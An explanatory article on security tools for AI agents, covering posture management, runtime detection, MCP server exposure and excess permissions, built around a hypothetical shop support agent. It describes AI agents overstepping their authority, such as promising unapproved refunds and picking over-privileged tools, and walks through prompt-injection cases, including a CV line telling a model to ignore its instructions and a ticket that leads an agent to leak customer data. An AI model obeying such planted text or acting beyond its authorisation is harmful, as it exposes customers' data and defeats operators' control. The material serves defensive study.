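# AI security posture management and AI detection and response for agent systems

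## What are these two kinds of tool, and where did they come from?

AI security posture management (AI-SPM) and AI detection and response (AIDR) are two kinds of security software for organisations that use artificial intelligence. AI-SPM software keeps an up-to-date list of an organisation's AI systems and checks their settings, permissions and connections for risks before anything goes wrong. AIDR software monitors the systems while they run, looks for attacks and unauthorised actions, and can intervene. Both names are recent and come from companies that sell these tools. The companies first used the names for protecting machine-learning models and chat applications, and now increasingly use them for protecting AI agents.

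### Agents, tools and permissions

A language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to work in several steps towards a goal someone gave it. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The scaffolding is ordinary code that sends the model the goal and a list of available tools, receives text naming a tool and its inputs, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer. NIST notes that organisations can deploy these systems with little or no human oversight. Its request covers systems that make lasting changes outside themselves, so it excludes chatbots that do not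 act on their own.

Each request to a tool in this loop is a tool call. Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is an MCP server. The release notes for the protocol's July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) include a short sample call with the method "tools/call", the tool "search" and a single argument, "otters". A call that deleted a customer's account would have the same form. The maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month for their main software kits. Downloads are a better measure of developers' interest than of the number of agents at work, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly.

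Suppose an online shop runs a support agent with tools for reading incoming tickets, querying the customer database and sending email. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for one order. The agent uses these tools to read her message, find the two charges and email her that the shop will look into a refund, without any employee handling the ticket.

The permissions behind each tool determine what the agent can do, whatever its instructions say about being helpful and discreet. The database tool logs in with a credential. The shop's developers may have issued one that opens only the orders of the customer who wrote the ticket, or one that can read and change every table, which is quicker to set up. The email tool may accept only the address on the ticket, or any address. The outcome of the double-charge ticket is the same either way, so nothing in daily use reveals the extra access.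 Here, a misconfiguration is a setting, permission or connection that gives an agent, or someone who can reach it, more power than its task needs.

### Prompt injection and overreach

The wide credential is dangerous because strangers write the tickets. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in his December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter has a model score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. The post also explains why the problem is so hard to fix.

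Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by marking which part of a query is command and which part is data, so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model has no such marking. It receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. Developers can label untrusted passages or train a model to discount instructions in them, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But he argues that they try to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and that the weakness may never be completely fixed. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a privileged program that a less privileged person can trick into acting for them.

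David C concludes from this that we should estimate the damage by assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call. By that rule, the support agent with the wide credential exposes the customer database to anyone who can fill in a contact form. An attacker could submit a ticket that asks the agent to "complete the account check" by mailing the last hundred customers' addresses to an outside mailbox.

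In 2025, researchers at General Analysis staged a case close to this one. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) gives the account of Supabase, the database host whose MCP server was used. The researchers planted instructions in data fields. When a developer used an agent to read those fields through the server, the instructions directed the agent to pull private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. A post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) adds that the planted text was in support tickets and that the agent, a coding assistant, used a database role that bypasses the limits on which rows a user may read. Willison stresses that a single MCP server combined private data, text from strangers and a channel back out. The shop's support agent has the same combination and needs all three to do its job.

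An agent can also do harm without an attacker through overreach, which means acting beyond what its user or operator authorised. While handling the double charge, the support agent might find forty other customers with the same fault and write to them all, promising refunds that nobody approved. NIST lists this risk separately from attacks, noting that an uncompromised model may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The distinction matters when choosing a tool, because a filter that searches tickets for malicious text would miss this case, where every ticket is honest.

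Security specialists outside the vendors' marketing departments also consider these problems at least partly new. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that agents bring novel threats and that established security practice remains relevant but needs adapting. The respondents were self-selected, so their agreement is weak evidence about how large the threats are.

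### Two working definitions

AI-SPM continuously lists AI systems and checks their settings, permissions and connections for risk. Security teams use it to find out what could go wrong with an agent. For the shop, a posture tool would list the support agent and flag that its credential opens every customer's record and that its email tool can send to any address.

AI detection and response (AIDR) tools monitor AI systems as they run, detect attacks or unauthorised actions, and respond to them. An AIDR tool would detect that one ticket had led the agent to query a hundred customers' records and then write an email to an outside mailbox, and it could block the email before it was sent.

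The posture finding holds even when no tickets come in and whether or not anyone ever exploits the fault, while the detection needs an event. CrowdStrike, a large maker of computer security software, makes much the same distinction in its announcement of its latest AIDR product, Falcon Guardian: "Posture tells you what could go wrong" (CrowdStrike, 2026). The announcement goes on to claim that only run-time control stops what is going wrong. CrowdStrike was launching a run-time product that day, and the claim understates what posture management can do. If the shop had narrowed the credential after a posture check, the agent could have followed the malicious ticket exactly and still found no other customer's address to send.

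Products often do both kinds of work. The same announcement lists the discovery and inventory of agents first among Guardian's new features, which is posture work under the definitions above. The two overlap because software cannot monitor an agent it has not found, and much of the AI in an organisation is shadow AI, meaning tools and agents that its security staff have not approved or do not know about. CyberDefenders' *What Is AI Detection and Response (AIDR)?*, a guide for security analysts, therefore describes AIDR as starting with an inventory. It distinguishes AIDR from posture management by the response, because posture tools catalogue risk but do not act on it in real time.

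AIDR means detection *for* AI systems, though the name can also be misread as detection that uses AI, so a virus scanner with a machine-learning engine does not qualify. CyberDefenders describes AI as the asset being protected rather than the engine. Expel's *What is AI detection and response (AIDR)?*, from a company that runs security monitoring for others, likewise defines the term by "what you're watching for, not what's doing the watching". Not all sellers keep to this definition. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to AIDR* opens with the protection of models, prompts and agents, then spends a long passage on how AI speeds up detection in general.

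Expel stretches the term to cover attackers' own use of AI, such as machine-written phishing, as part of a wider dispute over definitions. *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)*, a guide from ZeroThreat, which sells security testing, leaves that out for good reason. Existing email filters can learn to catch machine-written phishing, but catching an agent that strays outside its task requires records that older tools do not collect.

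### From classifiers to agents

The AIDR line began before chatbots were available to the public. In July 2022 HiddenLayer, a start-up in Austin, Texas, launched "machine learning detection and response", or MLDR. Its founders had worked at Cylance, an early maker of antivirus software that used a trained model to tell malicious files from harmless ones. In the launch notice from HiddenLayer (2022), the chief executive recalls leading the response after someone attacked that model through the product. Anyone who learned to fool the model could get past it at every customer that relied on it.

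SecurityWeek's *Startup raises $6M to develop machine learning detection and response (MLDR) platform* describes the four attacks that HiddenLayer meant to detect. In inference, an attacker studies a model's inputs and outputs to learn how it decides. In extraction, the attacker goes further and obtains private data from the model or a working copy of it. In evasion, the attacker uses what they have learned to get past the model, and in data poisoning, they corrupt its training data. None of these attacks relies on giving the model instructions, because a classifier doesn't follow instructions. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, according to David C.

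HiddenLayer said it could detect attacks on a model without access to the model or the customer's raw data, by converting the traffic to and from the model into numbers stripped of context and looking for patterns in them. This is a reasonable approach for a classifier, because someone probing one has to send it a large number of queries, and the pattern of those queries can reveal the probing even if nobody knows what they are about.

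Posture management for AI grew out of cloud security the following year. In November 2023 Wiz (2023) announced AI-SPM as an addition to its cloud security platform, which already scanned customers' cloud accounts for faults. According to the launch post, the first version listed the AI services and software libraries in an account, located sensitive training data, and traced the routes by which an intruder could reach that data. It also checked for misconfigured settings, such as a model endpoint without encryption on Amazon's SageMaker service or a data scientist's notebook with a public internet address on Google's Vertex AI. As an example of the risk, the post cited a leak at Microsoft, whose AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data. Wiz's *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)*, a later explainer, attributes that leak to a single misconfigured access token.

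Wiz billed itself as the first platform of its type with such features. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) disagreed, naming Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Orca Security among the firms already adapting their tools to AI threats. It did not dispute Wiz's separate claim to have coined the term AI-SPM. Agents were not yet the focus. The 2023 checks would have covered the cloud service that hosts the support agent's model and the storage behind it, but none of the published examples concerns which addresses an email tool will accept. Even the later explainer defines AI-SPM by models, pipelines, datasets and services, without naming agents.

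In March 2024, HiddenLayer introduced "AI Detection & Response for Generative AI" and described its platform as "formerly known as MLDR" (HiddenLayer, 2024). The software was now meant to protect applications built on large language models. It intercepted the traffic to and from an application, mostly prompts and replies, and could block a harmful exchange or alert the security team. The main concerns were data leaks and malicious use.

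CrowdStrike adopted the term in the autumn of 2025, describing itself as "pioneering AI detection and response". HiddenLayer had used the name for a product a year and a half earlier. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon AIDR, became generally available on 15 December. CrowdStrike (2025) said it protected the "AI prompt and agent interaction layer", so the description now included agents as well as employees who paste company data into chatbots. NAND Research's analyst note *CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian* describes the release more modestly, as a tool that monitored staff AI use and blocked attacks in prompts.

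Falcon Guardian replaced Falcon AIDR on 1 September 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) calls Guardian "the evolution of" the older product, includes that product's functions in it, and keeps AIDR as the name of the category. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) highlights enforcement as the addition. Administrators specify which agents may run on a company computer, and the software blocks the rest. Guardian also links a user's prompt to the tool calls that follow and to what those calls do on the machine. A gateway that will inspect traffic between agents and the models and tools they use was announced but still in pre-beta at launch.

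Each time the software was applied to a new kind of system, it needed more information about what it was watching. HiddenLayer could offer to protect a classifier using only numbers, without context. With an agent, whether an action is harmful depends on the context. When the support agent looks up a customer's home address, the query is routine if that customer wrote the ticket but a data breach if a stranger did, even though the query is the same.

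## How does a posture tool find and assess AI agents?

*What is AI security posture management (AI-SPM)?*, a page by the security vendor Tenable, describes posture management as a cycle of six phases that runs from discovery to remediation. The tool has to find agents, record their components, map what they connect to, check the map against rules, and rank the faults so that someone can repair the worst ones first. If the tool misses an agent during discovery, it can't assess that agent in the later phases.

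### Four places to look

The first AI-SPM products scanned cloud accounts, and that is still the basic method. The tool uses the cloud provider's API to list the models, services and identities in the account. Vendors call this "agentless" scanning because it doesn't need an "agent" in the older sense of a program installed on each machine. Tenable's product covers Amazon's Bedrock and SageMaker and the equivalent services from Microsoft and Google, so if the shop hosts its support agent on Bedrock, a scan should find it. The scan only covers accounts that the organisation has connected, so it misses model access that a developer pays for with a personal card.

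Many agents never appear in a cloud account because employees build them inside business software such as Microsoft Copilot Studio or Salesforce Agentforce, which they can do without asking the IT department. To find these agents, a posture tool needs a connector, which is a login that lets it read the platform's list of agents. Emily Wise claims in *What Is AI Security Posture Management* that a tool limited to cloud-hosted models will miss most of the agents in most enterprises. She gives no count, and her employer, Zenity, sells tools with wider coverage. Each connector covers a single platform, so a posture tool can still miss agents that employees build on platforms without one.

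Code repositories give more detail, and do so before anyone deploys the agent. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a program that reads an agent's source code without running it. Developers usually write agents with frameworks, libraries that supply the loop between model and tools. In a framework, a single line may give an agent its tools or let it hand work to a second agent, but a general code scanner would treat that line as an ordinary function call. AgentFlow has rules for 143 such constructs in five frameworks. The researchers ran it on 5,399 public Python projects, at a median of 14 seconds each. It doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code or agents built from menus, and it does worse when developers have written their own loop. Source code alone also can't show whether anyone is running the agent, or with which credential.

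The fourth place is employees' own computers, where coding assistants and home-made scripts run with all the rights of the person who started them. A company's network filter may record a connection to a model service, but not which program opened it. An agent that uses a model stored on the laptop makes no outside connection for the filter to record.

### A test of endpoint discovery

For *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built an open-source detector for unsanctioned agents on Windows computers and measured what it caught. They argue that agents are hard to detect because they behave much like ordinary developer software. An agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, as does a package installer. For any agent, one can write a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. A detector that looks only at processes and connections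 must flag both the agent and its twin, or neither.

Their program, Agent Detector, therefore combines behaviour with identity. It is designed to run every hour, using information that Windows already keeps: running programs, open connections, installed software, configuration files and recently looked-up domain names. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for AI services. Connecting to a model service is weak evidence of an agent by itself, because simple chat programs do it too. Starting a command shell is also weak evidence, because build tools do it routinely. When one program does both, the detector reports a probable agent. Other rules look for local model servers, command lines typical of MCP servers, and settings that redirect model traffic to an unknown host. Agent Detector shows the user a notice to acknowledge, but doesn't read prompts or block anything.

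Canale and Soulis evaluated Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents they had written, three AI components that were not agents, such as an MCP server running alone, and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every few seconds with an invalid key while sending harmless commands to a shell. Of the harmless workloads, three were behavioural twins, five were developer tasks such as installing a package, and one was a command loop that had inherited an AI-related setting. Each case ran for about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. The researchers ran the whole test five times on one laptop, with three simpler detectors running alongside. The table shows the majority outcome over the five runs with ordinary user rights.

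| Detector | Agents caught (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the package installation, as expected. Agent Detector's perfect scores are much weaker evidence than they appear, mostly for reasons Canale and Soulis give themselves. They had corrected the program after it failed on one harmless workload and four agents, so those five cases no longer test it fairly. It caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it caught 11 of the 12. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its precision (the share of its alerts that are right) runs from 0.74 to 1.00 and overlaps with those of the behavioural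 rules.

Timing is a bigger problem in real use. Many model services share their IP addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector can identify a connection only while the domain name the program looked up is still in Windows' cache. In the tests, names stayed there for at most five minutes, and OpenAI's for less than one. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opened its connection half an hour earlier. Canale and Soulis also scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that worked in short bursts, and found it 15 times. The detector completely missed three other agents: one that ran for five seconds, one inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

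Commercial products are easier to find than home-made scripts because they leave folders and records behind, while a script leaves almost nothing once it stops. On the first author's computer, the detector agreed with a separate inventory script about every AI tool they checked, including some that were no longer installed. According to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint now discovers local agents too, but only from a list of known products, so it also misses home-made scripts. An organisation that scans its laptops can expect a fairly good list of branded agents but a patchy list of those its staff wrote.

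### The inventory and the bill of materials

The tool creates an entry for each agent it finds. According to Wise, the entry includes the agent's owner, configuration, permissions, tool integrations and memory. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a fuller format that also covers the scope of credentials and the points where a person must approve an action. An entry along these lines for the shop's support agent might read as follows.

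| Recorded | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Customer-service software team |
| Model | Provider, name and version |
| Instructions | Fingerprint of the system prompt and date of last change |
| Tools | Read tickets, query the customer database, send email |
| MCP servers | The server that offers the database tool, with its tool descriptions |
| Credentials | Database login that can read and change every table |
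| Data reached | Names, addresses and orders of all customers |
| Human approval | None before an email goes out |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text of the instructions. It changes whenever the text changes, so reviewers can notice an edit without storing a confidential prompt in the inventory.

Vendors often add an AI bill of materials, or AI-BOM. It is based on the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. An AI-BOM extends the list to AI components, though vendors disagree about which ones. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management*, a page of product documentation, applies the term to AI software packages and development dependencies. Wise also includes the models.

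Neither list is enough for an agent, because its behaviour also depends on text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding system prompts, the initial contents of memory, and MCP servers. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) explains why recording only an MCP server's name and version is not enough. The server also supplies a plain-language description of each tool, which the model uses to choose what to call, so someone who rewrites a description can change what the agent does.

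The links between components matter as much as the components. A reviewer who learns that the shop's code contains an email tool and a database tool also needs to know whether one agent can use both. Wang and colleagues ran three existing bill-of-materials tools on 100 agent projects. Trusera's produced 3,615 entries, but none was an agent or a tool that an agent could call. Drako's listed agents, prompts and tools without recording which belonged together, and Cisco's found 22 relationships in total. Wang and colleagues report that their own program, AgentFlow, found 1,008 links in the 98 projects it could analyse. However, they designed the comparison around what AgentFlow does, and a count of links doesn't show that the links are correct.

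### From a list to an attack path

A posture tool arranges these links as a graph whose points are people, agents, credentials, tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two separate graphs, one for who may use what and one for where information comes from and where it can go. Nothing looks wrong with the support agent on the authority graph, because the shop allowed it to query the database and send email, and it needs to do both. A reviewer can see the danger only by adding the information graph, which shows that strangers write some of the text that directs the agent's use of those two tools.

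An attack path is a chain through the combined graph. *ATAG* (2025), a method for drawing such graphs for agent applications, defines it as a series of steps in which each step's result is the precondition for the next. It begins at a point that an attacker can reach and ends at the attacker's goal. For the support agent, the chain has four steps:

1. Anyone can fill in the contact form, so an attacker can place text in a ticket.
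2. The agent reads tickets, so the attacker's text reaches the model.
3. The agent can call the database tool, whose credential opens every customer's record.
4. The agent can copy what it has read into an email, and the email tool accepts any address.

The map contains two ways for the data to get out, and narrowing the database credential to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket closes both. Restricting the email tool to the address on the ticket is a weaker repair. It stops an attacker from having the data sent to an outside mailbox, unless he wrote the ticket from that mailbox, but it leaves the second route open. The credential can change tables as well as read them, so the agent could write other customers' addresses into a field that the attacker sees on his own account page, much as the agent in the Supabase case did.

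Wang and colleagues automated a search of this kind. Their query reports a case when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the text can influence what the agent passes to that tool. It found such paths in 238 of the 5,399 projects (4.4%), most often leading to a tool that sends something out. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but they judged the tool too weak to count, for instance because it could only read a database. That judgement depends on the database, since for the shop, a read-only query over every customer is the first half of the leak. The researchers also examined 100 unreported agents with powerful tools and found nine missed risks.

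A path on the map shows that the settings permit an attack. It doesn't show whether the model would follow the planted text, and some of the connections may never occur in practice. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) warns that its own permission graph is an abstraction unless someone can tie each link to a workflow that could really happen.

### Rules, scores and repairs

Once the map is built, the tool checks it against rules. Some rules cover single settings, and Tenable's examples include disabled logging and public exposure. Others cover combinations, such as an agent that reads text from strangers and also holds a credential for private records. Wise also checks the agent itself, including whether its instructions are worded too permissively. Palo Alto Networks lets customers write their own rules.

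Rules about excess permission are hard to automate because no setting records how much access an agent's job requires. The support agent's login opens every table, but its job requires only one customer's orders. A scanner can read the login's access from the settings, but someone at the shop has to supply the job's requirements, or the tool has to guess them from the agent's description or past activity.

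A scan of a large company can produce more findings than anyone can repair, so the tool ranks them. Vendors describe the factors: Wise names the data an agent can reach, the people who can use it and the actions it can take, and Tenable scores a test model with made-up data below a live one that exposes company secrets. A published formula comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that issues security guidance. Its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, AIVSS, reached version 0.8 in March, according to a press release by Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, applies the older version 0.5, which works like this:

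AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic score) ÷ 2 × 0.97

CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, runs from 0 to 10. The agentic score uses the same range and reflects ten factors, including autonomy, tool use, memory and unpredictability. The multiplier of 0.97 applies to attacks that researchers have demonstrated but not observed in live systems.

Suppose an analyst gives the support agent's attack path a base score of 8 and an agentic score of 5. The combined score is 6.3. If a colleague considers the agent more autonomous and enters an agentic score of 7, the combined score is 7.3, which is above the 7.0 threshold for "high" on the usual CVSS scale. The agentic score is meant to add the dangers of agents, but averaging it with the base score can lower the result. *Beyond the Mandate* reports a threat with a base score of 8.9 and a combined score of 6.3. AIVSS and CVSS scores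 should not appear in the same ranked list.

Dutta and Moharir tested how much a ranking of agents depends on the scoring formula. Their main formula uses six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, outside exposure, persistent memory and weak governance, such as missing logs or approvals. They scored 13 open-source agents with this formula and with a second one that used different weights. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. However, the labels, such as "moderate" or "high", matched for only 46% of the agents. Dutta and Moharir conclude that the score can help sort agents for review but should not be used to certify them.

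Some methods rate whole types of agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores hypothetical autonomous agents, including customer-service agents that resolve tickets by themselves, on twelve dimensions and generally places them in its high-risk tier. These ratings may help a company decide which projects to review, but they cannot show whether the shop's agent became safer after the developers narrowed the credential.

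All these numbers are judgements of severity, not measured probabilities, so an agent that scores 8 is not necessarily twice as likely to be attacked as one that scores 4. Estimating that probability would require records of how often agents with given settings came to harm, and the scoring methods are not based on such records.

Repair means changing the settings. Tenable's list includes revoking excess access and hardening a model's configuration, either with guidance for staff or through automated policies. Dutta and Moharir match each type of risk to a remedy. For an agent that communicates with outsiders, they suggest approval before sending and a list of permitted domains. Automation suits a public endpoint that nobody meant to publish. It is riskier for the support agent's credential, because removing access to a table the agent needs could stop it from finding the double charge. The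 shop's developers would have to test the new login, and a new scan could then confirm that the path is gone.

### What a scan cannot know

A scanner can read conventional software's instructions in advance, but an agent chooses its next step partly from what it has just read. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a research agent that can search the web or pass work to a second agent that sends email. Nobody can tell from the code whether either will happen on a given day. AgentFlow therefore records every step that the program permits, including paths that no run will ever take. Similarly, a scan at the shop cannot examine tomorrow's tickets, because they do not exist yet.

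Settings also change after a scan. A developer may add a tool, or the operator of an outside MCP server may rewrite a tool description without telling the organization using it. The model can also be hard to identify. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* notes that customers of closed models cannot fingerprint the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and must rely on the provider to confirm which version they are using.

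Wise recommends updating the inventory whenever a platform reports a change, instead of waiting for the next periodic scan. This records changes sooner, but only for agents on platforms that send such reports, so it does not help with a script on a laptop. Dutta and Moharir tested the comparison of successive inventory entries by making 33 changes to the entries for their 13 agents, such as removing an approval step or switching off logging. Their program identified all 33. Because they edited the same fields that the program compares, the test shows only that it can detect changes recorded in the inventory. It would miss the change if a developer gave the database credential broader access and nobody updated the entry.

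An agent can also exceed its authority when its settings are correct. Even with a narrowed credential and a restricted email tool, the support agent could promise a customer an unapproved refund, and no scan of its permissions would reveal that.

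## Which misconfigurations do posture tools look for, and how common are they?

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) published ten checks for misconfigurations in agents made in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents from menus. Each comes with ready-made queries that search an organisation's agents for the fault. The post opens with a help-desk agent much like the shop's support agent. Someone on the support team connects it to a company database through an MCP tool, then switches off the agent's sign-in because only colleagues are supposed to use it. Microsoft counts more than half of the ten faults in this simple agent.

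Microsoft says its researchers see all ten in real organisations but gives no figures. Most evidence of how common these faults are comes from scans of the internet or public code, and it covers some faults much better than others.

### Agents and servers that anyone can reach

An agent's maker may turn off sign-in for testing and forget to turn it back on, or may think sign-in is optional. Anyone with the link can then use whatever the agent can use. Copilot Studio warns makers who choose "No authentication", and administrators can block that option. A milder fault is sharing an agent with the whole company. Users still have to sign in, but a temporary warehouse worker can open an agent meant for the finance team, and so can an intruder who has stolen that worker's password. Sharing the agent only with the group that needs it fixes this.

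MCP servers often lack a login for a different reason. A local MCP server runs on the same computer as the agent and programs elsewhere can't reach it, so it doesn't need a login. A remote server has a web address that other programs can reach. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the protocol's designers had local servers in mind and specified web access later, without making authentication the default. As a result, a developer who takes the quickest route to a web server gets one that anyone can call.

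The usual fix is OAuth, a standard by which a user signs in to a service and the agent's program receives a token with limited permissions. In March 2025, four months after its release, the protocol adopted OAuth for remote servers, but a server can still leave it out. If the shop put its database server online without a login, an attacker could list the server's tools and run the customer query himself, without needing to trick the support agent.

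Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, counted how often this happens. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected services, and sent each address the opening message of an MCP session. Of these, 7,973 answered as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the live servers by hand and found one mistake.

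| Login required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key (a password for programs) | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues then looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one belonged to a company's customer-management system. Although the company had meant it for internal use, anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

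An open server therefore shows only that strangers can call its tools. Those tools may not reach anything valuable, the server may have no agents using it, and its owner may have left it open on purpose. A public weather service, for example, has no reason to ask for a login. Internet scans also miss servers inside company networks and on laptops, so the 40.55% figure is weak evidence about the servers that a typical company runs for its own staff.

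Zhou and colleagues tested the OAuth logins of 119 servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total, many of which could let an attacker take over a user's account. They had to exclude most OAuth servers before testing, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the result may not hold for the best-protected servers.

Padilla's own scan in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers over four runs. Of the 414 tested, 91.8% lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some of them require a fixed token or an API key instead. Only one run counted servers whose tools needed no credential of any kind, and it found 106 of 464, or 23%. The 91.8% is probably also inflated because Padilla excluded servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, which is how a well-protected server would normally answer.

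Padilla also counted 687 tools that appear to run operating-system commands for callers without a login. A stranger who can use such a tool may be able to take over the machine that runs the commands. The count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, though, and Padilla doesn't report how many servers offered these tools.

Personal agents can also be exposed to the internet. OpenClaw is an agent designed to run on its owner's device, and only programs on that device should be able to reach its gateway. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a scheme for classifying agents, reports that checks in late March 2026 found about 500,000 copies reachable from the internet. Some owners had exposed their copies deliberately, while others had misconfigured Docker, a program for packaging and running software. *ASTELD* takes the number from other reports, so it is less trustworthy than a count from a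 scan with a published method.

### Permissions wider than the task

Developers rarely know in advance exactly what an agent will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that, as a result, a fixed set of permissions that covers every task will often exceed what any one task requires. The support agent, for example, needs one customer's orders to resolve the double charge and another customer's orders for the next ticket.

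Human users and older software also have more access than they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that automatically build and test software. Excess permissions persist partly because most of them go unused.

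Agents often use privileges they don't need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes an earlier test, ToolPrivBench, in which eleven models commonly chose a more powerful tool than the task required, especially after something had failed. Telling the models to use the least powerful tool helped only a little after repeated failures. In the newer experiments, labelling each tool with its privilege level reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model that showed the problem at a measurable rate. Labels are easy to add, but a model can ignore them, so they aren't a substitute for removing tools the agent doesn't need.

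Permissions can be too broad in several places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates the choice of tools from the inputs an agent may give them and the data they return. The shop's agent needs its email tool, but the tool's recipient field accepts any address. One of Microsoft's queries looks for agents with this fault, where the model can choose who receives an email. The database tool returns home addresses, though the agent needs only dates and amounts to find a double charge. The shop could fix both problems without removing either tool.

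A more thorough fix is to issue new permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a person's access for every piece of work. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary access and issue only that. An attacker's text can't make the agent misuse a credential it never receives. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may request more access than anyone intended. At the shop, the attacker writes the ticket, so the software that sets the agent's access would have to rely on the verified account behind the ticket and disregard what the ticket requests.

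Some agent platforms don't offer such fine control. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, which has only four permissions for the tools in its sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what a program can access.

Excess permission is hard to count because, as *SkillScope* (2026) notes, the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. User complaints give a rough idea. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies the security weaknesses described in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw. Access problems, including broad permissions and exposed interfaces, made up 35% of the 521 weaknesses, about twice the share of injection problems. These figures reflect what people notice and report, which may differ from what is most common.

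### Agents that use their maker's access

In Copilot Studio, a tool can sign in as the person using the agent or the person who made it. If it signs in as the maker, every user gets the maker's access. For example, the head of customer service might build an agent for her staff and connect it with her own login, which also opens the refund accounts. A trainee who can't open those accounts himself could then ask the agent what is in them.

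The database would record his query under her name. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes giving agents credentials tied to hardware, examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials. It identifies four recurring kinds of failure, including this lack of attribution, in which the service can't distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person whose access it uses.

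According to a Microsoft post, makers use their own credentials for convenience during testing or because some tools default to them. The post also says that Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default and warns makers who change this. Because some tools differ from the general default, administrators still have to check each one.

The usual fix is to have the tool sign in as the person using it, so that the trainee sees only what he already has access to. This doesn't work for the shop's support agent, because no employee is present when it handles a ticket. The agent needs its own account with only the access its work requires.

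### Secrets in instructions and configuration files

While testing an agent, a developer may paste a password or an API key into its instructions and leave it there. Anyone who can read the instructions can then copy the password or key and use it without going through the agent. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) names a published example, the Excel Master MCP Server, which contained a readable key for Google's Gemini model. Strangers who use such a key heavily could run up a bill of hundreds or thousands of dollars.

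MCP servers need many such keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of the services behind these servers don't support OAuth, so users must supply a long-lived API key, often through an insecure configuration file. Other software on the computer may be able to read that file. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a popular "code formatter" that also searches nearby folders for files with database passwords.

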